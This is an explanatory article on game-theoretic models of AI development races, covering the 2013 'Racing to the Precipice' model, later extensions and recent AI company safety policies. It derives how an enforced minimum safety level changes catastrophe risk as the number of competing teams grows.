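# Game-theoretic AI race models with an enforced minimum safety level

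## What is an AI race model, and what does a safety floor mean in one?

An AI race model is a small mathematical game in which several competitors try to be the first to build a very powerful AI system, and each can finish sooner by taking less care. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these games to work out how much care the competitors will take and how likely the race is to end in disaster (the catastrophe risk). Many of the models predict that this risk rises with the number of competitors. A safety floor is a rule that no competitor may fall below a set level of safety. It is an open question whether such a rule would stop the risk from depending on the number of competitors, only limit how high the risk can rise, or push the competition into something the rule does not cover.

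### The parts of a race model

The competitors may stand for companies, research teams or states, and all or most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe AI development as often "winner-takes-most" and contrast it with climate change, where the difficulty is usually that people are reluctant to make a personal sacrifice for a result that everyone shares. A competitor in a race has a further reason to skimp on safety, because being careful may let a rival win.

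Each competitor has to choose between care and speed. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes this as a trade-off between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making the system safe.

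Finally, there is a disaster that harms all the competitors, even those that took every precaution. A firm that drops out of the race suffers it too, as the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) notes in its summary of the same work. This shared harm gives even a selfish competitor some reason to be careful, but often not enough, because a competitor that cuts corners gets the full benefit of its improved chance of winning while its rivals bear part of the added danger.

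Most of this design predates the debate about AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces it to the economics of patent races, citing Loury (1979), Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987). In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to make the invention gets the patent. AI race models keep this contest but add the risk that the winner's haste destroys the prize and much else.

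A race model applies only to the extent that AI developers are racing. Han and colleagues point out that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all contests, whereas AI markets may support many systems, some open and some proprietary, at different prices and for different uses. Companies can also cooperate, for example on shared safety benchmarks. When coming second is still profitable, companies have less to gain from neglecting safety.

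### Nash equilibrium, with two competitors

To predict what the competitors will do, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose competitors A and B can each run a careful project, which has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, or a hasty one, which has a 30% chance. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one is hasty, it always wins. Only the winner completes its system. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 20, because the loser shares in some of the benefits. If there is a disaster, both get nothing.

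| Choices | A's expected points | B's expected points | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 54 | 54 | 10% |
| A hasty, B careful | 70 | 14 | 30% |
| A careful, B hasty | 14 | 70 | 30% |
| Both hasty | 42 | 42 | 30% |

When both competitors are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 54 points. If A switches to haste, it becomes the certain winner and can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 points, while B can expect only 0.7 × 20 = 14. B can raise this to 42 by switching too. If either then switched back alone, its expected score would fall from 42 to 14. Haste on both sides is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both competitors would prefer to be careful together, which would give each 12 more points and carry a third of the risk.

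Both competitors understand the danger here, and neither has made a mistake. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, as each trims its safety a little in response to the other's cuts.

Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the numbers. If the hasty project had only a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, a competitor that switched to haste alone would expect 50 points, less than the 54 it would expect under mutual care. Mutual care and mutual haste, at 30 points each, would then both be equilibria, and the competitors would have to decide whether to trust each other to stay careful. It therefore matters which game AI companies are playing, and there is no agreement on this. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, rejects the usual comparison.

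### What a safety floor is, and what it can fix

Modellers often express a competitor's care as a safety level, the probability that no disaster occurs if that competitor wins. The careful project above has a safety level of 0.9 and the hasty one 0.7. A safety floor is the lowest safety level that any competitor is allowed to choose.

A floor of 0.6 would change nothing in the example, because both competitors are already above it. A floor of 0.9 rules out the hasty project. Each competitor then expects 54 points instead of 42, and the catastrophe risk falls from 30% to 10%. This floor is binding, meaning it is above the level the competitors would have chosen without it. The remaining 10% is the risk from the careful project, which a floor of 0.9 doesn't reduce.

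Both competitors gain from a rule that restricts them both, although each would gain more if it alone could break the rule. This helps explain why companies that race hard may also ask for regulation, even if they have little public spirit. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

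In the example the floor applies directly to the outcome, the probability of no disaster. This is the simplest kind of floor to model and the hardest to write into a rule. Early versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contained something close to it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the company used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. But nobody can measure such a probability directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a risk threshold has been passed. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety, and says they may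 disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like.

A floor can instead apply to an input, such as the share of money, staff or computing power that a competitor devotes to safety. For example, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. An auditor can count people and money far more easily than estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but two companies that devote the same share to safety may build systems that are not equally safe.

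A floor can also apply at release, so that no competitor may launch a system until it has passed a test. This leaves each company free to choose how it works before release, but the test has to measure the right thing. Much of the practical debate concerns such rules, including proposals for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

A finding that a safety floor works when it guarantees a minimum probability of no disaster may not hold for a floor that is a spending rule or a release test, because a competitor could comply with either and still run a dangerous project.

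### Two ways in which the number of competitors matters

More competitors can raise the risk by changing how the existing ones behave. The racing effect is the change in each competitor's chosen level of safety caused by adding competitors. For example, a company that would feel able to spend another three months on testing with one rival may not feel able to with nine. The Harris School reports an effect of this kind in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, where each firm moves a larger share of its resources from safety to speed as more firms enter.

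More competitors can also raise the risk even if nobody's behaviour changes, because there are more systems that could each cause a disaster. The exposure effect is this added risk, with the safety of each system held fixed. Similarly, a region that goes from two chemical plants to ten should expect more accidents, even if it runs them all to the same standard.

Whether a model has an exposure effect depends on what happens to the losers. In the example above, only the winner completes its system, so there is only one possible source of disaster, and a third or fourth competitor could do harm only by making the others rush. If several advanced systems are in use together, as Han and colleagues think possible, each one is a possible source of disaster.

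A binding floor limits the racing effect because competitors cannot cut safety below it. It does not reduce the number of systems, so it can ease the exposure effect only by making each system safer. A regulator who saw accidents increase as companies entered the market could not tell from the number of accidents alone which effect was responsible, and might tighten a floor that already limited racing as much as a floor can.

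### Why the question is live in 2026

Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, told the Harris School that where being first carries enormous rewards, their model challenges competition policy's usual assumption that more rivals are better for the public. If the racing effect is strong, a government that broke up a large AI company or helped new ones enter could make every company in the market less careful. Mergers would have the opposite effect, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but it also concentrates a powerful technology in fewer hands. A common safety floor is attractive because it would regulate safety directly, rather than the number of companies.

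AI companies now describe their own position in similar terms. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

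A company that wants to loosen a promise has a reason to blame its rivals, so statements like these are weak evidence on their own. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but they accept that the collective action problem is real. They also note that the old pledge was less firm than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards.

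Under the July 2026 version of the policy, much of Anthropic's caution depends on what its competitors do. The company commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have catastrophic risk under control. In other circumstances, it says it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't promise to. In the two-competitor example, this is close to offering to be careful if the other side is too.

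In the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make the risks of AI more acute. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, backed the approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That month, Anthropic and other leading companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

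On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators, and would also limit speed. This was still a proposal in early December. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", meaning that individual states should remain free to demand more.

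Anthropic has slowed down somewhat on its own. It has paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gives it six more weeks for safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company can hold back without a common rule, at least for a few weeks, though Amodei called the delays costly. Voluntary promises have also proved hard to keep in full. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, but Mowshowitz wrote in December that the evaluators had been let in but had not received everything promised.

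## Why does the original race model predict more danger with more teams?

The idea that extra competitors make an AI race more dangerous owes a lot to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites it, while warning that whoever is willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. The risks in the 2013 model are often much higher than 10%. With one simple choice of settings, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 90% with ten.

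### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is how quickly it could build AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk because the losers never finish their systems.

A team that builds a successful AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival succeeds, each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e is their enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

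Each team's capability is drawn at random, independently of the others', with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ determines how much that loss matters relative to differences in capability. If μ is 1, taking full precautions lowers a team's score by as much as the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams. If μ is 5, it lowers the score by only a fifth of that gap, so capability affects the score far more than skipping precautions does.

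### When no team knows how capable it is

Armstrong and colleagues solve the race under three different assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their staff and funding but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. In this case all n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n.

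If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and it wins any race it would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of such a race is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ.

The cut also makes the team's system slightly more dangerous, which hurts the team if it was going to win anyway. The probability of that was 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

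As long as the gain is larger than the cost, every team keeps cutting. They stop when the two are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The catastrophe risk is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

An extra rival makes caution less valuable to each team, because a team's own caution matters only if that team wins. It doesn't make cutting corners any more useful. A team wins half the time against one rival but only one time in ten against nine, and whenever it loses, it has given up points for safety without any benefit. The whole increase in risk comes from teams taking less care as they race. Extra teams don't add risk by building more systems, since only one team ever completes one.

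Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. The risk stays at zero up to a threshold. When μ is 5 and enmity is 1, the risk is zero with up to five teams, 17% with six, and 50% with ten.

### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

In the second case, information is private, meaning that each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x is the strongest with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, and in equilibrium the strongest team always wins. Cutting safety by ε therefore costs it ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The gain is again es multiplied by the added chance of winning, which is now ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting gain equal to cost leaves es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution is a straight line:

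s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Stronger teams are more careful. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. With ten teams, teams with those capabilities would choose 0.08 and 0.02.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the catastrophe risk by averaging over all the capabilities the winner might have. The risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

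In the third case, information is public, so every team knows every other team's capability. The leader's choice of safety level depends only on Δ, its advantage over the second-best team. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.5, and enmity is 1. The runner-up considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it is willing to drop its safety level to zero, for a score of 0.5. The leader can match that score with a safety level of at most 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win. To beat it, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety level to just below 0.3, for a 30% chance of the full prize. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth half the prize, which is just as good, so it has no reason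 to cut its safety level to win.

The catastrophe risk in this case is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, the risk is higher than this by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). More teams increase the risk because they reduce the leader's average lead, which is μ/(n + 1). For a μ of 1, that is a third of a point with two teams and an eleventh with ten. Extra teams are dangerous because any of them might turn out to be close to the leader. A newcomer that everyone knows to be weak doesn't change the risk, since only the top two teams affect it.

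When enmity and μ are both 1, the private and public formulas happen to give the same answer, n/(n + 1).

| Number of teams | Risk with no information | Risk with private or public information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The first few additional teams cause most of the increase in risk. Without information, the third team adds 17 percentage points and the tenth adds about one. A merger would therefore reduce the risk far more in a race of three teams than in a race of ten, where the remaining teams would still take almost no precautions.

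### When extra teams make the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can reduce the risk in only one case, when information is private and the capability range is large. The table below applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5.

| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |
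| 10 | 0% | 17.4% | 37.6% |

The racing effect is still present in the private column. With two teams, any team with a capability of 1.5 or more chooses full safety. With five, the threshold rises to 3, so more teams are willing to take risks. But a team below the threshold can win only if every other team is below it too. The chance of this is 9% with two teams and a little under 8% with five. When all five teams are below 3, the most capable is usually close to 3 and fairly careful, so the average risk is 17%, compared with 33% when both of two teams are below 1.5.

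The exception covers only a limited range of team numbers. In this example the risk is lowest with four teams, at 1.25%, and then climbs. By the tenth team the threshold for full safety has passed 5, which no team can reach, so every team takes risks. For any fixed μ and enmity, adding enough teams will bring the danger back. Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting teams up to exploit this exception. They say it would help only in very specific situations, and that somebody would have to make sure the new teams couldn't remember each other's capabilities.

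### Why knowing more can be worse

The other surprising result is that, in every version of the race, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. Once it knows its own capability, it can take more risk when it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see when a rival is close and cuts safety as far as it must to stay ahead.

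Private information is safer than public information when enmity is at its highest, but not always at lower enmity, so the paper's abstract is too simple in saying that danger increases with how much the teams know. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the risk is 50% without information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. For large values of μ, private information is safer than public information, because it is dangerous only if all the teams are weak, while public information is dangerous whenever the top two are close in capability.

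Information also matters less as the number of teams grows. In the first table, complete ignorance lowers the risk by 17 percentage points with two teams and by one point with ten.

This would be hard to turn into policy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability range and enmity are low, and to keep it to themselves otherwise, but they admit that secrecy can damage the trust any agreement needs. *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that spreading the result could itself do harm if teams respond by becoming more secretive.

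### If a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins, however narrow the margin. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an essay on an online forum, attributes much of the race to the bottom to this rule. If two teams are tied, either can turn an uncertain result into a certain win by giving up a tiny amount of safety. The other can then do the same, and this can continue until very little safety is left.

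The essay replaces this cliff with a slope, on which a little more speed brings a slightly better chance of winning. A team should then move effort from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of building a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative expected loss if the rival wins)

Ignorance of capabilities has a similar smoothing effect, and the same condition reproduces the 2013 formula for teams without information. A cut of ε lowers safety by a fraction ε/s and raises the chance of winning by a fraction nε/μ, while the relative loss from a rival's victory is e. A team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as s is above μ/(en). A commenter below the essay concludes that extra information probably isn't a problem, since few real races have a sharp cutoff between winning and losing. Nobody can be sure who will win, and a company that comes second may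 still do well.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) works this out in detail for two states. In its model, a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves those odds. At the lowest decisiveness, luck determines the winner, and at the highest, the model matches the 2013 model. When decisiveness is low, both states choose full safety, because reducing safety gains them almost nothing. In the cases with no information and private information, any increase in decisiveness raises the risk, except where the risk is zero.

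They confirm that a race is at least as safe when states know nothing about capabilities as when each state knows only its own. But making all capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only in decisive races. In their main example, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a state that leads by a tenth of a point wins about 65% of the time. If chance plays a larger role than that in AI development, openness about capabilities makes it safer.

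Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important findings on fission. As the route to a bomb became clear, the Americans became secretive and hurried, and they went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller feared it could ignite the atmosphere. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because the researchers chose them as illustrations. In the missile case, the United States also built more weapons, which is different from taking less care over each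 one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two states, so they can't show how uncertainty changes the effect of extra competitors, but their rule is easy to extend to n equally capable ones. If d is decisiveness and e is enmity, a competitor that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by εd(1/n)(1 − 1/n). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives a safety level of n/(de(n − 1)), or full safety if that is above 1. With an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 4, the safety level is 0.5 for two competitors and 0.28 for ten, and it never falls below 0.25. In the 2013 model, teams known to be equally capable would take no precautions. Extra competitors still make the race more dangerous in the extended model, but only to a limited extent, even without regulation.

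### If losing is not so bad, or rivals are not alike

The 2013 model also depends on the teams' enmity, which is how badly they want to avoid losing to each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement under which the winner gives away a share τ of its profits. Firms may value these donations less than their own profits, and the donation enmity, w, measures how much less on the same scale as ordinary enmity. The firms then behave as if their enmity towards each other had been multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

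Suppose five firms have an enmity of 1, μ is 1 and all capabilities are public. The catastrophe risk is then 83%. If the firms agree to give away half of any winnings, and w is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk to 70%. If they pledge everything, they have no reason to race. Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain from signing such a clause before a leader emerges, and that the gain is largest when the race is most dangerous. Each firm would still have to trust the winner to pay, because the clause might be hard to enforce against a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

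Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other and suffers equally from a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much a disaster matters to them, and assume it matters less to autocracies than to democracies. They find that a democracy takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. A single reckless competitor may therefore do more damage than several cautious ones, and a count of competitors would not show this.

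A team may race even without enmity. In an example from the forum essay, as corrected by a commenter, a careful team faces a reckless rival and can catch up by becoming just as reckless. The careful team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. It should still cut its safety somewhat if its chance of winning is below a quarter, because doing so makes it more likely to win in place of the more dangerous team.

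Weak competitors may be less of a worry. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses a race between a technology leader and a laggard, and concludes that a low-capability laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety, which makes it more optimistic than it might otherwise be. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety also affect the outcome, both states took less care. With an enmity of 1, no information, and equal contributions to overall safety, the two states' safety levels halved because each state received only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

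### Would the teams let it come to that?

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, without talking to the others, and nobody can set a minimum or make a deal. In *AI races*, an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because all of them would have better options. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing their safety research.

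In the 2013 model, the more teams there are, the more each gains from a deal not to race, relative to its expected payoff from racing. Take two teams without information, with enmity and μ both at 1. If they race, each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If they instead toss a coin and the loser drops out, the remaining team can take full precautions, and each team's expected payoff before the toss is 0.5. With ten teams, drawing lots raises the expected payoff from 0.01 to 0.1.

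Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that well-informed companies would passively accept a 90% chance of disaster, but it is less reassuring about smaller risks. Companies that stopped cutting safety at a level of 0.9 would have avoided a race to the bottom, but they would still face a 10% chance of catastrophe and have less to gain from negotiating to remove it.

Teams may also break an agreement that would make them all better off. Suppose the team that loses the coin toss secretly carries on while the other, believing itself alone, takes full precautions. By choosing a safety level of about 0.82, the cheating team would win two races in three. Its expected payoff would be 0.54, compared with zero if it kept its word, because at an enmity of 1 it places no value on the other team's success. The agreement would need an outsider who could check that the losing team had stopped.

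Publishing safety research is easier to verify, and it could help by reducing the number of points a team loses for each unit of safety. Halving that number would have the same effect as doubling μ. Two teams would then choose full safety without any further agreement, but with ten teams the risk would fall only from 90% to 80%.

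## What happens in that model when no team may go below a set safety level?

The teams in the 2013 model would all gain from a deal to take more care, but each would gain even more by breaking it. An enforced safety floor makes breaking the deal impossible. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum safety level, m, and can stop every team from going below it, even in secret, while the rest of the model stays the same.

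Nobody seems to have published a solution to this version of the race. Armstrong and colleagues did not include a minimum safety level in their 2013 model, and the nearest published models apply minimum standards to different games. The results below are therefore derived from the assumptions of the 2013 model, with each step shown so that readers can check it. They have not been peer reviewed.

With a safety floor of m, the winner's safety level is at least m, so the catastrophe risk is at most 1 − m. Most of the examples below use a floor of 0.4 because it is close to what the teams in the model choose for themselves, which makes it easy to see when the floor matters. That floor allows a risk of up to 60%, which no regulator would aim for.

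### If no team knows anyone's capability

Without information, all n teams cut their safety level, s, to μ/(en) or to the floor, whichever is higher. The floor therefore makes a difference only if it is above μ/(en), in which case the teams would prefer to go lower.

It remains to check that no team would rather be more careful than the floor requires. Suppose one team raises its safety to m + d while its rivals stay at m. Its chance of winning falls from 1/n to (1/n)(1 − d/μ)ⁿ. Winning is now worth m + d to it and losing is worth (1 − e)m, a difference of em + d. Its expected gain from being in the race is the product of the two:

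(1/n)(1 − d/μ)ⁿ(em + d)

This falls as d rises, provided that em + d is larger than (μ − d)/n. If m is above μ/(en), that is true for every d, so no team has a reason to leave the floor. The equilibrium is

s = max(m, μ/(en)), up to a maximum of 1

The floor starts to bind when the number of teams passes

n* = μ/(em)

Below n*, the risk rises with each new team, as it does without a floor. Above n*, it stays at 1 − m however many teams join. For example, with enmity and μ both at 1 and a floor m of 0.4, n* is 2.5. Two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the floor doesn't affect them. Three teams would choose one third without the floor, so it holds them at 0.4, and the risk stays at 0.6 if more teams join.

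With the floor, the risk in this case no longer depends on the number of teams, but each team still has an incentive to go below the floor. A team at the floor that could cut its safety slightly would gain em/μ − 1/n per unit cut, which is 0.07 with three teams and 0.3 with ten. Adding teams therefore increases the temptation to cheat, which matters if a regulator can miss a breach.

### If each team knows only its own capability

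Without a floor, a team of capability x gains as much as it loses from a small cut in safety when es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability.

Teams at the floor all have the same safety level, so s′ is zero among them. One of these teams would gain by taking more care only if its capability were above

x₀ = em(n − 1)

Teams weaker than x₀ therefore stay at the floor. Stronger teams follow the same balance as before, but their safety level now starts from m at x₀, where without a floor it would start from zero at a capability of zero. If k stands for 1 + e(n − 1), every solution of the balance equation has the form x/k + C/xᵏ⁻¹, where C is a constant. Without a floor, C is zero. With a floor, C has to make the safety level equal m at x₀, which gives

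s(x) = x/k + (m/k)(x₀/x)ᵏ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1

The first term is the safety level the team would have chosen without a floor, and the second is the extra safety it chooses because of the floor. So the floor also makes teams above it safer. With two teams, enmity and μ at 1, and a floor of 0.4, a team with a capability of 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.4 without the floor and 0.5 with it. The strongest possible team goes from 0.5 to 0.58. Weaker rivals now have to give up points for safety, so a stronger team can give up some more of its own.

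The extra care disappears as teams join, because x₀ rises. With two teams, x₀ is 0.4, and only teams with a capability below that are at the floor. With three, x₀ is 0.8, and there is a 51% chance that all three teams are below it. With four, x₀ is 1.2, which no team can reach, so every team is at the floor. The risk stays at 1 − m once the number of teams is at least 1 + μ/(em), which is one more than n*.

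To find the risk below that point, the chance of disaster, 1 − s(x), has to be averaged over all the capabilities the winner might have. When enmity and μ are both 1 and x₀ is no more than 1, the winner's average safety level is

mx₀ⁿ + (1 − x₀ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1) + mx₀ⁿ⁻¹(1 − x₀)

With two teams and a floor of 0.4, this comes to 0.064 + 0.312 + 0.096 = 0.472, so the risk is 52.8%. With three teams, it comes to 0.205 + 0.148 + 0.051 = 0.404, so the risk is 59.6%, just below the cap.

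### If everyone's capability is public

When capabilities are public, the leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up won't overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ to win. Without a floor, the leader is secure only if the runner-up doesn't want to go that low, which is the case when s is no more than Δ/e. With a floor, the leader is also secure if the runner-up isn't allowed to, which is the case when s − Δ is no more than m. The leader can use whichever condition allows it more safety:

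s = max(Δ/e, m + Δ), up to a maximum of 1

In the earlier example, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader could set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without falling behind, so the risk was 70%. A floor of 0.4 limits the runner-up's score to 0.1. The leader can match that with a safety level of 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. The leader's safety level is the floor plus its whole lead, whereas teams without information stop at the floor.

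To get the average risk when enmity and μ are both 1, multiply 1 − m − Δ by the probability density of the lead, n(1 − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹, and add up over leads from 0 to 1 − m. (A leader that is further ahead than that takes full precautions.) The result is

(1 − m) − (1 − mⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

The part after the minus sign is the benefit of having a lead. It shrinks as teams join, because the leader is then less likely to be far ahead. The risk therefore keeps rising towards 1 − m without reaching it.

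### How the three cases compare

The table shows the catastrophe risk without a floor and then with a floor of 0.4, for an enmity and a μ of 1.

| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% → 50% | 67% → 53% | 67% → 29% |
| 3 | 67% → 60% | 75% → 60% | 75% → 36% |
| 5 | 80% → 60% | 83% → 60% | 83% → 43% |
| 10 | 90% → 60% | 91% → 60% | 91% → 51% |

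How much the floor reduces the added risk from more teams depends on what the teams know. Without information, going from two teams to ten adds 40 percentage points to the risk if there is no floor and 10 if there is one. With private information, the floor cuts the increase from 24 points to 7. With public information, it cuts the increase only from 24 points to 22, although it still makes the race much safer for any given number of teams.

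The floor also reverses the original finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In this example, public information is the safest case in every row. Once a close rival can't drop all its precautions, a team can use its lead to be safer, but only if it can see how far ahead it is.

A low floor is enough to cause this reversal. Public information becomes safer than no information once the floor is above roughly 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 0.17 for two teams and less than 0.01 for ten. A low floor reduces risk much less when information is private, because it then directly affects only the weakest teams, which seldom win. With two teams, a floor of 0.1 lowers the risk by about ten percentage points when information is public but by only one when it is private.

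The reversal does not always occur, however. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, teams without information take full precautions anyway. With public information, a floor of 0.4 lowers the risk from 10% to 7% for two teams, from 22% to 15% for five, and from 38% to 25% for ten, but the race is still safer when teams have no information. With private information, the floor makes little difference, and the risk is still slightly lower with five teams (1.2%) than with two (1.9%).

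In this model, requiring companies to reveal how advanced their systems are, on top of enforcing a safety floor, would help in a close race where haste matters a lot. But it could make things worse if companies differ widely in skill and would be careful anyway.

### How high the floor has to be

A higher floor lowers both the cap on the risk and n*, so the risk stops rising at a lower level and with fewer teams. The next table gives the risk for two and ten teams at three floors, again with enmity and μ at 1.

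| Floor | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50%, 90% | 66%, 90% | 57%, 81% |
| 0.4 | 50%, 60% | 53%, 60% | 29%, 51% |
| 0.9 | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 1%, 4% |

A safety floor of 0.1 is almost useless. Without information, it starts to bind only after the tenth team, when the risk is already 90%. An eleventh team would add no further risk. If risk stops rising as more companies join, a regulator shouldn't count that as a success, since it may only mean that all of them are equally reckless.

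Risk can rise steeply with the number of teams and still be low. With a safety floor of 0.9 and public information, it almost quadruples, from 1% with two teams to just under 4% with ten. That is a much larger relative change than in any unregulated race in the first table, but everyone would still be much safer than in a race where the risk is 60% regardless of the number of teams.

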